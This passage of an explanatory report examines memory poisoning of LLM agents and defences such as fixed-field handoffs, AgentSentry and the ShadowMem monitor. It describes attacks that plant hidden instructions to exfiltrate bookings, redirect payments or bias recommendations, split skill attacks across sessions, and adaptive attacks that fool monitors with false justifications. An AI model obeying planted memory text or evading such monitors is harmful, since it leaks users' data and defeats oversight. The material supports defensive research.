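| Memora | 97.8 | 86.2 | 23.6 | 20.4 | 38.7 |

The share of later tasks affected is the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate at which the agent acted on what it retrieved. For A-MEM, this is 89.8% of 23.4%, or 21.0%. Four systems stored the text in nearly every run, so most of the differences between them arose at retrieval. Mem0 stored it less often, perhaps because its fact extraction sometimes left the instruction out.

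A system can also store the hostile text without ever showing it to the agent. In one Graphiti run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the memory held an exact copy, but the search returned only facts about relations and omitted the instruction. In one Memora case, by contrast, the search found a harmless fact, followed its link to the session it came from and brought the hostile text into the context. Checking only the entries that match a search would have missed it.

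The researchers then repeated the test with text optimised for each memory system. The share of runs in which at least one later task was affected ranged from 30.1% with Graphiti to 71.0% with A-MEM. With Letta, the retrieval rate rose only from 64.9% to 72.2%, but the agent acted on 64.1% of retrievals instead of 23.6%, so most of the gain came from making the text more persuasive once the agent had read it.

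The attack often had no visible effect when the text first arrived. With Graphiti and the optimised text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim during the poisoned task in 4.3% of runs, but did so in some later task in 30.1%. A reviewer who checked only the poisoned task would have seen nothing wrong in most of the runs that later failed.

The text optimised against GPT-5.6 Luna also worked on GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash, though success varied widely. With GPT-5.4 mini, it affected 2.2% of Graphiti runs and 84.9% of Memora runs. With GLM-5.3 Flash and Letta, the agent retrieved the text in every later task but acted on it in only 15.1%. A memory system's risk therefore depends on the model that uses it.

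The study tested no defences, so these figures describe memory with no special protection. Each of the five systems also used its own search rules and returned a different amount of text, so the study compares complete products and can't show which feature made one safer than another.

### Mixed work and long histories

Real assistants handle more than one kind of work, and their memories are rarely empty. The researchers therefore built 31 sequences that mix all four domains and ran each with all four of the attacker's aims, for 124 runs per memory system. They then repeated these runs after loading the memory with harmless conversations, averaging 48 sessions and about 500 messages per run. Both tests seem to have used the optimised text. Each cell below gives the percentage of later tasks affected, then the percentage of runs with at least one affected task.

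| Memory system | One domain | Mixed domains | Mixed domains after a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 44.0 / 71.0 | 8.2 / 46.8 | 4.7 / 31.5 |
| Graphiti | 9.3 / 30.1 | 2.7 / 25.0 | 1.5 / 12.9 |
| Letta | 46.3 / 50.5 | 14.3 / 37.9 | 0 / 0 |
| Mem0 | 21.0 / 39.8 | 6.4 / 32.3 | 2.6 / 21.8 |
| Memora | 29.8 / 66.7 | 8.4 / 60.5 | 5.3 / 45.2 |

Mixing domains reduced the share of tasks affected mainly because agents tended to ignore irrelevant instructions, such as one about payments during a search for a rental car. A-MEM retrieved the text in 66.0% of tasks outside the text's target domain, compared with 82.0% inside it. But the agent acted on only 5.4% of the retrievals outside the domain, compared with 27.3% inside it.

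Giving each domain its own memory would block attacks that cross domains, but most of the problem would remain because most of the affected tasks were in the target domain. About a quarter of the later tasks were in that domain, so the published rates imply that it accounted for around two-thirds of the affected tasks in every system except Graphiti. In Graphiti, it accounted for all of them.

The long history helped because it gave the systems more entries to retrieve instead of the hostile text. A-MEM's retrieval rate for that text fell from 70.0% to 38.0%, and Memora's fell from 74.4% to 44.2%. When either system retrieved it, the agent acted on it about as often as before, roughly one time in eight or nine.

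A long history changed Letta's results the most. In the mixed-domain runs without one, the text's effect barely faded, and it still affected about 15% of tasks more than 30 tasks after it arrived. This fits Letta's design, because anything that gets into the core memory appears in every later context. With a long history, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the agent never acted on the text. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory and how it summarises new material.

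Another test supports this. When the researchers inserted the text halfway through a single-domain run instead of at the start, the share of later tasks affected fell from 46.3% to 6.7% with Letta but rose slightly with Mem0, from 21.0% to 25.0%. Some systems may be most at risk when an assistant is new and its memory is nearly empty.

### Why 5% of tasks can mean 45% of runs

After a long history, Memora's rate was 5.3% of later tasks but 45.2% of runs. Both figures describe the same 124 runs. The average run had about 21 tasks after the poisoned one, and a single affected task is enough for the whole run to count. If every task had an independent 5.3% chance, the expected share of runs would be

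1 − (1 − 0.053)²¹ ≈ 68%

The measured figure is lower than predicted partly because the runs varied in length, from 4 to 59 later tasks. At 5.3% per task, a run with 4 later tasks has a 20% chance of being affected and a run with 39 has an 88% chance, for an average of 54%. If the same 43 tasks were split almost evenly between the two runs, the average would be 69%. Uneven lengths lower the average because the extra tasks in a long run often come after that run has already been affected. Using the actual lengths lowers the prediction from 68% to 59%.

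The remaining gap between 59% and 45% arises because failures cluster within runs. The published rates correspond to about 138 affected tasks in 56 runs, or about two and a half per affected run. Independent failures would have been spread over about 73 runs. But tasks in the same run share a memory, so several later tasks are likely to fail if the system stores the text in a form that is easy to retrieve and persuades the agent. The whole run is safe if the system loses the text at the start. The agent may also have carried out some of the four aims more readily than others, which would concentrate failures further.

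Letta's results with the ordinary text are more extreme, with 15.3% of tasks and 16.7% of runs affected. If the affected runs were of average length, the agent must have carried out the attacker's aim in about 90% of the later tasks in those runs.

The more useful figure depends on the harm. If one fraudulent transfer could empty an account, the share of runs matters most. If the attack leaks one invoice at a time, the share of tasks better reflects the total loss.

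### Originals and copies

Hostile text can return because the original entry is still in memory, which Yang and colleagues call persistence. It can also return through propagation, when the system writes it into new entries or adds it to existing harmless ones during later tasks. For example, an agent retrieves an instruction to send $10, makes the payment, and saves a record of the payment.

With the ordinary text, 60% to 82% of retrievals involved only original entries, depending on the system. Another 13% to 32% included both originals and copies, and at most 8% included only copies. The optimised text raised the share of retrievals with at least one copy from 40% to 63% with A-MEM, and from 23% to 54% with Letta.

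The benchmark's software leaves retrieved text out of the record it saves after each task, to avoid copying old memories into new ones. The instruction still spread to new memories, presumably because the agent repeated it in its own messages and actions. Deleting the original note may therefore leave behind copies that still work.

Copies may also make the instruction more persuasive. The researchers suggest that several matching memories can look like an established requirement or precedent. With shared memory, the expense assistant's lenient decisions could build up into an apparent precedent even though each claim gets a fresh context.

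### Files, skills and other agents

Files and project notes can also serve as memory, especially if the software loads them automatically. Xie and colleagues tested 486 cases in shopping, travel and finance, and their attacks survived a cleared conversation in 41.9% of cases. They found that channels the software always loaded brought the planted text into every later context, while channels that depended on a search did so about half the time. An instruction file that loads at the start of every task is therefore a particularly valuable target.

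The attacker's aim mattered even more. Planting a false fact worked 73.6% of the time on average, changing an action 35.5% and changing a preference 6.8%. The supposed receipt waiver for Leeds is a false fact, so the expense assistant would face the kind of attack that succeeded most often. Four widely used filters detected at most 14.8% of the attacks when the text arrived and at most 36.2% when it was retrieved from memory, so a write gate that relied on one of them would let most of the attacks through.

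In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once the harmful text is already in memory. In 104 of their tasks, a stored rule links an innocent phrase in the user's request, such as a reference to a standard testing procedure, to a dangerous action. On these tasks, the rate of unsafe outcomes averaged 42% across 12 models. The average was 9% when the hostile instructions were in outside content the agent read during the task, and 62% when they were in a poisoned skill, a reusable package of instructions and scripts.

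The gap between 42% and 9% suggests that agents are more likely to act on text in their own memory than on text from a web page, but the tasks also differed in other ways. The memory tests began with the text already stored and retrieved, and each request contained the phrase needed to trigger the rule. A complete attack would therefore succeed less than 42% of the time.

An agent can write a bad skill without an attacker's help. *SkillPoison* (2026) warns that when agents turn past successes into reusable guidance, they can drop the conditions under which it applied. If finance approved an exception for one trip, the expense assistant might save "approve Leeds meals without receipts" as a general procedure.

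Skills from outside suppliers carry a different risk, because two of them can be combined in one attack. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested attacks in which one skill leaves a harmless-looking note in the workspace and another uses the note as a reason to run a harmful script. They ran both stages in one session, then in two sessions that shared the workspace, and finally ran the second stage alone.

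| Model | One session (%) | Two sessions (%) | Second stage alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.3 | 95.3 | 14.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.8 | 60.6 | 8.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 63.1 | 6.0 |

Splitting the attack across sessions raised the success rate for all three models, but with roughly 80 to 130 cases per model, only DeepSeek's increase is clearly too large to be chance. The researchers think the agent treats the note as settled fact in the second session because it didn't see the note being written. Giving it a summary of the first session made little difference. The success rates for the second stage alone are low partly because the researchers had excluded any case in which an attack through the second skill alone succeeded.

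In this test, a fresh context with a shared workspace was a weaker defence than one continuous session. The agent could no longer see how the note came to exist, but the note was still in the workspace. Earlier experiments by Isak and Dressman found a similar disadvantage when attackers split a harmful goal across fresh sessions, but in those experiments the attacker had to carry the results from one session to the next.

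Memory can also connect different agents. In April 2026, Unit 42, the threat-research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a problem with the starter toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for building agents. According to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, the toolkit's default permissions let any agent read and poison the memory of every other agent in the same account. Amazon's cloud division responded that these default roles "should never be used in a production system". If a company kept them, another agent could still write to its expense assistant's memory even if the company fully reset the assistant.

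### Demonstrations and observed abuse

Unit 42 had already demonstrated a complete memory attack on another Amazon service in October 2025. The researchers built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents and turned on its memory, which saves a summary of each session. Posing as a user, they then gave the assistant a link to a malicious web page. Hidden text on the page got instructions into the summary without affecting the assistant's visible reply.

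When the user came back days later to book a trip, the software put the summary into the assistant's system instructions. The assistant made the booking normally but also sent the booking details to the attacker's server. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack affected only the person who had supplied the link. Developers can keep these memories for up to 365 days, so a successful attack can keep working for a long time.

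The researchers tested the attack on their own assistant, with Amazon's optional protections turned off. Unit 42 agrees with Amazon that the built-in check on user input and the filter for prompt attacks can stop this version of the attack. A single demonstration proves that every step is possible, but not how often the attack would work against a protected product.

Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence the memories of real users' assistants, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. The companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on a website, which opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. Along with a request to summarize the page, the prompt includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. The assistant may treat this instruction as the user's wish because it arrives through the user's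 chat window.

Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in fields including finance, health and law. All were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Free tools supply the code for the buttons, so adding one takes very little technical skill.

Microsoft observed these attempts but didn't measure how many assistants stored the instructions or later gave biased advice. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot. The 6.8% success rate that Xie and colleagues found for changing preferences is another reason to doubt that most of these prompts achieve much. But agents in that experiment often resisted by keeping to the decision criteria they already had. Someone who simply asks an assistant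 to suggest a good accountant supplies no criteria, so a stored recommendation could have more influence.

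## How can one task pass information to the next safely, and at what cost?

Many tasks depend on earlier results. The expense assistant can't recognise a duplicate claim without some record of earlier ones, and a coding assistant that forgets yesterday's design decisions may undo them. Most systems that reset between tasks therefore still pass some information to the next task, and the form of that information largely determines what an attacker can pass along with it. A common choice is a short summary in ordinary language, which is one of the hardest forms to check.

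### Summaries that pass a filter

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, tested whether a summary can carry hostility that a filter no longer detects. They used GPT-4o mini to simulate short chains of replies to political posts from Reddit. They made two versions of each thread, telling the first agent to be hostile in one and constructive in the other. The later agents had the same neutral instructions in both. After each message, the model updated a running summary of up to 80 words, which each later agent read along with the message it was answering.

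Detoxify, an open-source classifier, rated every summary and reply for toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for a filter. Across 200 pairs of threads, no summary reached 0.5. The average was 0.085 in the hostile threads and 0.0007 in the constructive ones. To find out whether the later replies still differed, the researchers calculated what they call the sub-threshold propagation gap:

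SPG(τ) = E[tox(reply) | tox(M) < τ, hostile start] − E[tox(reply) | tox(M) < τ, constructive start]

Here M is the summary the agent had read, τ is the filter's threshold and E is an average. The measure counts only replies that followed a summary the filter would pass. These replies averaged 0.141 in the hostile threads and 0.001 in the constructive ones, a gap of 0.140. A summary that passes might, for example, mention a heated discussion with strong disagreement, which contains no insult but still primes the next agent to argue.

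The team then varied what later agents could read and where the software cleaned it.

| Condition | Gap |
|---|---|
| Summary and previous message, no cleaning | 0.140 |
| Summary alone, no cleaning | 0.097 |
| Software rewrites any summary that scores above 0.5 | 0.086 |
| Software leaves toxic messages out of the summary | 0.103 |
| Software redacts toxic messages before storing or summarising them | 0.0004 |
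| Software rewrites toxic messages before storing or summarising them | 0.0006 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that software should clean text before summarising it, because a filter may have nothing left to detect afterwards. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks in the table. Cleaning messages early also cleaned the raw messages that later agents read, so the near-zero gaps can't be credited to better summaries alone. Leaving toxic messages out of the summary also cleans the text early, although the researchers group it with the late controls, and it still left a gap of 0.103. This suggests that much of the influence probably passed through the raw messages.

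Some of the published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If no summary scored above 0.5, a rule that rewrites summaries above 0.5 should have changed nothing, yet the gap fell from 0.140 to 0.086. At least 99% of summaries supposedly scored below 0.03, which would cap their average at about 0.035, but the combined average for the two kinds of thread is 0.043. When agents saw only the summary, the average toxicity of later replies rose by 0.012, far less than the gap of 0.097.

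The effect also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B the gap was only 0.015 without any cleaning, and rewriting the finished summaries cut it to 0.003. Both models are small and date from 2024. They were told to include the "tone of the discussion" as well as its key points, so a summariser that kept only facts might pass on less. Rude replies in a simulated forum are also very different from help with a crime. The study is best read as showing that a summary can pass a filter and still influence the next reader, though Shnaidman's neutral summaries usually removed the effect of earlier pressure.

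### From nothing to free text

A developer can choose among several forms of handoff, listed here roughly from the strictest to the loosest.

| What may cross | What an attacker can still convey | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing through the software, though the attacker can resend the text | All earlier results |
| Fixed fields with checked values | A false value that passes the checks | Anything the designer didn't foresee |
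| Facts with a recorded source | A false statement from a source the system trusts | Facts without an accepted source |
| Text in separate memories for each user, domain or trust level | Any text, to later tasks that use the same memory | Useful connections between memories |
| Text that passes a write gate | Text that looks harmless when it arrives | Legitimate notes that the gate rejects |
| Text that the user approves | Whatever the user doesn't notice or understand | Time and attention |
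| Free-text summaries | False facts, instructions and tone | Details that the summary omits |

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-developed version of fixed fields, which adapts the dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text. It can send the model with the tools whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance, but no free text. The software also keeps lists of values short so that an attacker can't spell out a sentence as a string of numbers.

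In the shopping agent built by Jacob and colleagues, the quarantined model turns each customer review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. If a review contains an instruction to buy something else, these numbers can't carry it. No injection attack succeeded against this agent or against the calendar and bug-fixing agents they built the same way. But a fake review can still earn the highest support score, and the researchers' guarantee covers only instructions, not false information of this kind.

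### A handoff for the expense assistant

For claim 15, the assistant needs to know whether the employee has already claimed the same dinner and how much they have claimed for meals that day. Each earlier task could leave this record:

| Field | Permitted values | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number | Whole number | The expense system assigns it |
| Employee number | A number on the staff list | The expense system takes it from the login |
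| Date of meal | A date in the past 90 days | The employee enters it, and code compares it with the card statement |
| Amount | $0.01 to $10,000 | The employee enters it, and code compares it with the card statement |
| Itemised receipt | Yes or no | The model that read the attachments |

Ordinary code can search these records for the same employee, date and amount, so the assistant doesn't need to read them. The code gives the assistant two values, such as "possible duplicate: no" and "other meals that day: $0". An attacker could still make a bad attachment look like an itemised receipt, or pay in cash so there is no card statement to compare. Either trick could cause the assistant to receive a false value, but not a new rule.

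Suppose the developer adds a "notes" field for anything unusual. After the first claim, the model writes, "Finance is waiving receipts for the Leeds office", and the next fourteen tasks read it. The sentence has only 48 characters, so a length limit wouldn't keep it out. A yes-or-no field and a three-way choice together allow six messages, while 200 characters of lower-case letters and spaces allow about 10²⁸⁶. A safer design replaces the notes with a list of reasons, such as "lost receipt" or "manager approved", and has code look up the manager's approval before accepting that reason.

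Fixed fields can also pass on a precedent. If the record included earlier decisions that the assistant could read, the assistant might see five approvals without a receipt and infer that receipts don't matter. This would prime the assistant even though no sentence in the record was hostile. The record above leaves decisions out for that reason.

Keeping such facts in code can make an agent more reliable even without an attacker. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, gave agents simulated procurement projects in which users asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others that were already complete. With only the transcript, Qwen3-235B completed 38% of projects without an error. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, a direct instruction each turn to 84%, and code that refused invalid actions to 98%. In one project, the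 agent said that the checklist marked a step as done, then repeated the step.

These results are for a model that did not reason before each turn, and reasoning narrowed the gaps. Enforcement also depends on correct code. On another benchmark, where software had to judge from free text whether an action was due, showing the record to the agent worked at least as well as enforcement. A smaller model did worse with enforcement than with the plain transcript. Code should therefore enforce facts it can establish, such as whether the company has already paid claim 15, and leave judgements to a model or a person.

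### Sources, separate memories and approval

Some useful information won't fit into fixed fields, but the software can record its source and treat a finance department's policy differently from an employee's remark about it. For example, the software might label "Leeds doesn't need receipts" as "employee note, claim 1" and prevent anything with that label from changing how the assistant handles later claims. The software has to attach the label itself, because a model that has read hostile text might name a false source. An attacker would then need to alter the real policy page or persuade someone in finance to do so. However, the model may ignore the label if it is only more text in the context.

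Separating memories by user or domain limits where a planted note can spread, but the MemoryDojo results suggest that most of the harm occurs in the domain the attacker targets. Separating memories by trust level is often more useful. For example, text from the web can go into a memory that only tasks without access to payments or private data may read. The software can still misidentify the source of text, as it may with the "Summarize with AI" buttons.

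A write gate is meant to keep harmful text out of memory. *MemPoison* (2026) distinguishes between entries that are openly harmful, those that do harm only when a search returns them together, and those that do harm only after a trigger. Checks at storage mainly stop the first kind. A gate that examines one note at a time could easily accept both "Leeds follows the northern policy" and "The northern policy waives receipts", which together imply that Leeds waives receipts. *MemPoison* also covers checks at retrieval and on the agent's behaviour, and finds that no single type of defence is enough on its own.

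Not every gate checks for safety. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much*, A-MAC decides what to store purely by how useful it is. By that measure, a receipt waiver would rate highly for an expense assistant. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection give incomplete protection against memory poisoning, so a developer can't simply reuse one as a gate. A better gate would examine the original text before a model summarises it, take its source into account, and compare new entries with what is already in memory.

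Asking the user to approve each entry works best when entries are short and rare. If an assistant asked, "Remember Harbor Clearing as your preferred recipient?", many users would notice that they had never chosen it. Approval is much weaker for a long summary, because a person may find nothing wrong with the wording that Detoxify missed. It also assumes that the approver is honest, and the clerk in the expense example might be trying to help a friend.

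### Cleaning text as the agent reads it

Software can also check text when the agent reads it. AgentSentry, from Zhang and colleagues, reruns an agent's next step after each tool result. It treats stored notes as untrusted, like emails and web pages, so it could also check what the agent reads from memory.

The software saves the agent's state at that point and compares up to four versions of the next step. It uses either the user's real request or a neutral question about whether the text is trying to control the agent, and combines each with the original text or a cleaned copy. The most informative comparison keeps the real request and changes only the text:

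S = p(action | request, original text) − p(action | request, cleaned text)

With one deterministic run of each version, both probabilities are 0 or 1. If S is 1, the agent proposes the action only when the suspicious passages are present. AgentSentry also checks for influence that builds up over several steps.

In one test of AgentSentry, a calendar entry contained hidden instructions to read the user's email and forward it. The agent first proposed looking up a contact, then creating the lunch event the user had asked for. It still proposed both actions when the hidden instructions were removed, so AgentSentry allowed them. The agent next proposed reading the unread email, but it did not propose this with the instructions removed, so AgentSentry blocked the action. The agent then finished booking the lunch.

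With AgentSentry, none of the 949 attacks on each of three models succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.39% per model. Without a defence, the average success rates were between 26% and 39%. Two of the models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are old. AgentSentry also intervened in between 2% and 5% of harmless tasks. In office tasks under attack, Qwen3-Max completed 92% of users' requests with the full system, which lets the agent continue after an alarm, and 55% when the software stopped at each alarm.

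AgentSentry was less effective in longer workflows. In 96 workflows where the harmful text was separated from its effect by up to 24 items, or had passed through memory, 11 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also designed 36 attacks to exploit the defence's methods. Of the 19 that worked on an undefended agent, two also worked against AgentSentry, and both supplied a false recipient as if it were ordinary information. Like fixed fields, AgentSentry can remove an instruction but can't verify that an address is correct.

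### A memory for the guard

ShadowMem keeps a separate memory for a safety monitor, which the agent never reads. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, took the idea from the shadow stack, a protected copy of important addresses that a computer checks to prevent hijacking. Before each action, a small model updates its notes on the user's intent and any warning signs, then judges the action from those notes:

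mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

decision = J(aₜ | mₜ)

Here mₜ is the shadow memory, sₜ₋₁ is what happened in the previous step, aₜ is the proposed action, and M and J are two roles of the same 4-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained the model to make correct decisions and to keep information that would matter later. Before training, it blocked everything, including every harmless task.

The main test used chains of tool calls that each look innocent alone, such as finding a confidential file, looking up an outside contact and sending an email. ShadowMem reduced the success rate of these attacks on an agent using GPT-5.1 from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. It used 7,000 extra tokens per task, compared with 12,900 for a trained judge that reread the whole record. In a separate test on three other models, ShadowMem reduced the success rate of long-running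 prompt-injection attacks from at least 93% to zero.

When attackers knew ShadowMem's design and targeted both its notes and its judge, their success rate with the tool chains rose to 12.5%. It reached 25% when a strong coding agent could also read the notes and the judge's reasons after each failure. In one successful attack, the user asked the agent to delete a confidential document and explained in advance why it was marked confidential, why colleagues had access and why deleting it was safe. The monitor recorded these explanations as facts because it had no way to check them.

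These success rates for the tool chains are all consistent with a test of only 24 attacks, in which 8.3% is two successes and 25% is six. With two successes in 24, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. A breakdown by attack length, which must have used more cases, gives rates between 4.6% and 10%. The study excludes memory poisoning and ordinary jailbreaks, and the memory it tests lasts for only one run of the agent. Keeping the same notes across tasks might help detect harmful goals that an attacker has split up, but nobody has shown that this version of ShadowMem can do it.

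### The cost of isolation

The most obvious drawback of isolation is that users have to restate their preferences, and agents have to find the same files or work out the same facts again. This matters more when the tasks are closely related. Discarding the history made little difference to average success on most of the ordinary work that Froger and colleagues tested, but it would do far more harm in a software project where each task builds on the last.

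Isolation can also reduce the number of tokens the model reads, because each new turn in a conversation resends all the earlier ones. Suppose the expense assistant's instructions take 2,000 tokens and each claim adds 1,000. The model reads about 150,000 tokens to process fifteen claims in one conversation, but only 45,000 if each claim is a fresh task. The saving disappears if each fresh task needs an extra 7,000 tokens to recover information that the conversation would have kept. Prompt caching also makes resent text cheaper, so isolation may save proportionally less money than tokens.

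Checking the information passed between tasks takes time and computation. On harmless tasks, AgentSentry increased the average time from 17 to 38 seconds and the number of tokens from about 4,700 to 11,700. Human approval is even slower. A clerk who spends 15 seconds checking a note for each of 200 claims needs 50 minutes, and will probably read the last few less carefully than the first.

### When losing the history helps

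Dropping earlier context can also improve ordinary work. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, a 2025 paper by Laban and colleagues, compared giving models a complete instruction in one message with giving them the same instruction piece by piece. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) reports that performance was 39% lower on average in the piecemeal version, and more than 60% lower on some tasks. Models often guessed at missing details too early and then failed to recover when the user supplied them.

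Newer models still have this problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with five models on 627 instructions, covering tasks such as coding, mathematics and database queries. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and up to 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. These losses suggest how much a user might gain by restarting with one request that leaves nothing out.

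To test whether the models' own earlier replies were causing the failures, the team replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers but made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong, a net gain of 108 right answers, or 5.6 percentage points. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call functions but fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because earlier drafts of a program are useful.

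Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, so the researchers reran 40 poor conversations with Qwen3-14B without editing them. Removing the earlier replies still scored 0.358 higher than these reruns. Replacing the replies with filler of about the same length worked as well as replacing them with a single word, so the benefit didn't come just from a shorter history. But discarding replies at random, or keeping only the latest ones, would be a poor rule. When the team removed one reply at a time from failed or weakened conversations, most removals made no difference, some made the answer worse, and a reply's distance from the end barely predicted its effect.

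A second model can write a consolidated request that keeps what the user has asked for and drops the first model's mistaken guesses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes a mediator that turns ambiguous messages into explicit instructions and recovers much of the lost performance. Training may eventually make this less necessary. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), small models learned from their own answers to requests given in full. When the information arrived in pieces, they then reached 92% to 100% of their performance on full requests.

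The security of a consolidated request depends on what its writer has read. A writer that has read only the user's messages can't pass on instructions from a poisoned web page, but one that has read the whole transcript is producing a free-text summary, with the same risks. Consolidation also offers no protection from a hostile user, since Ha and colleagues found that jailbreak conversations often work just as well when condensed into one message.

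### Choosing a level of isolation

The right level depends mainly on these questions:

- **Who can put text into the task?** A private conversation with one trusted user needs less isolation than a system that reads claims, emails or web pages from strangers.
- **What can later tasks do?** A biased restaurant recommendation is easier to put right than a payment or a deleted file.
- **What do later tasks need?** If they need a total or a yes-or-no answer, there is no reason to give them a summary.
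- **Can someone check and undo it?** Text that nobody can trace to its source is hard to remove, especially once the agent has copied it into other notes.

A rough calculation can help when losses are small and frequent. The expected saving per task is

s × d × L

where s is the share of tasks that someone attacks, d is how far isolation lowers the attack's success rate, and L is the loss from one success. If one claim in a thousand is an attempt to get a $610 dinner approved, and isolation lowers the success rate by 23 percentage points as in the invented trial, it saves about 14 cents per claim. Against the attacker who adapts to the reset, where the drop was only five points, it saves about 3 cents. The company can compare these figures with the cost of extra tokens and staff time. An average like this is a poor guide where a single success could be disastrous, and in those cases the stricter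 design is usually worth its cost.

Fixed fields and a fresh context for each claim clearly suit the expense assistant, because the claims come from many people and later tasks need very little from earlier ones. A personal assistant could keep short preferences that the user has approved, as long as those preferences can't authorise a payment. A coding agent needs much more from earlier tasks, so it makes sense to let it read the project's files but require a person to review any change to the instructions that load automatically. Someone working alone on a long document can reasonably keep the whole conversation and restart with a complete request when the answers begin to go wrong.
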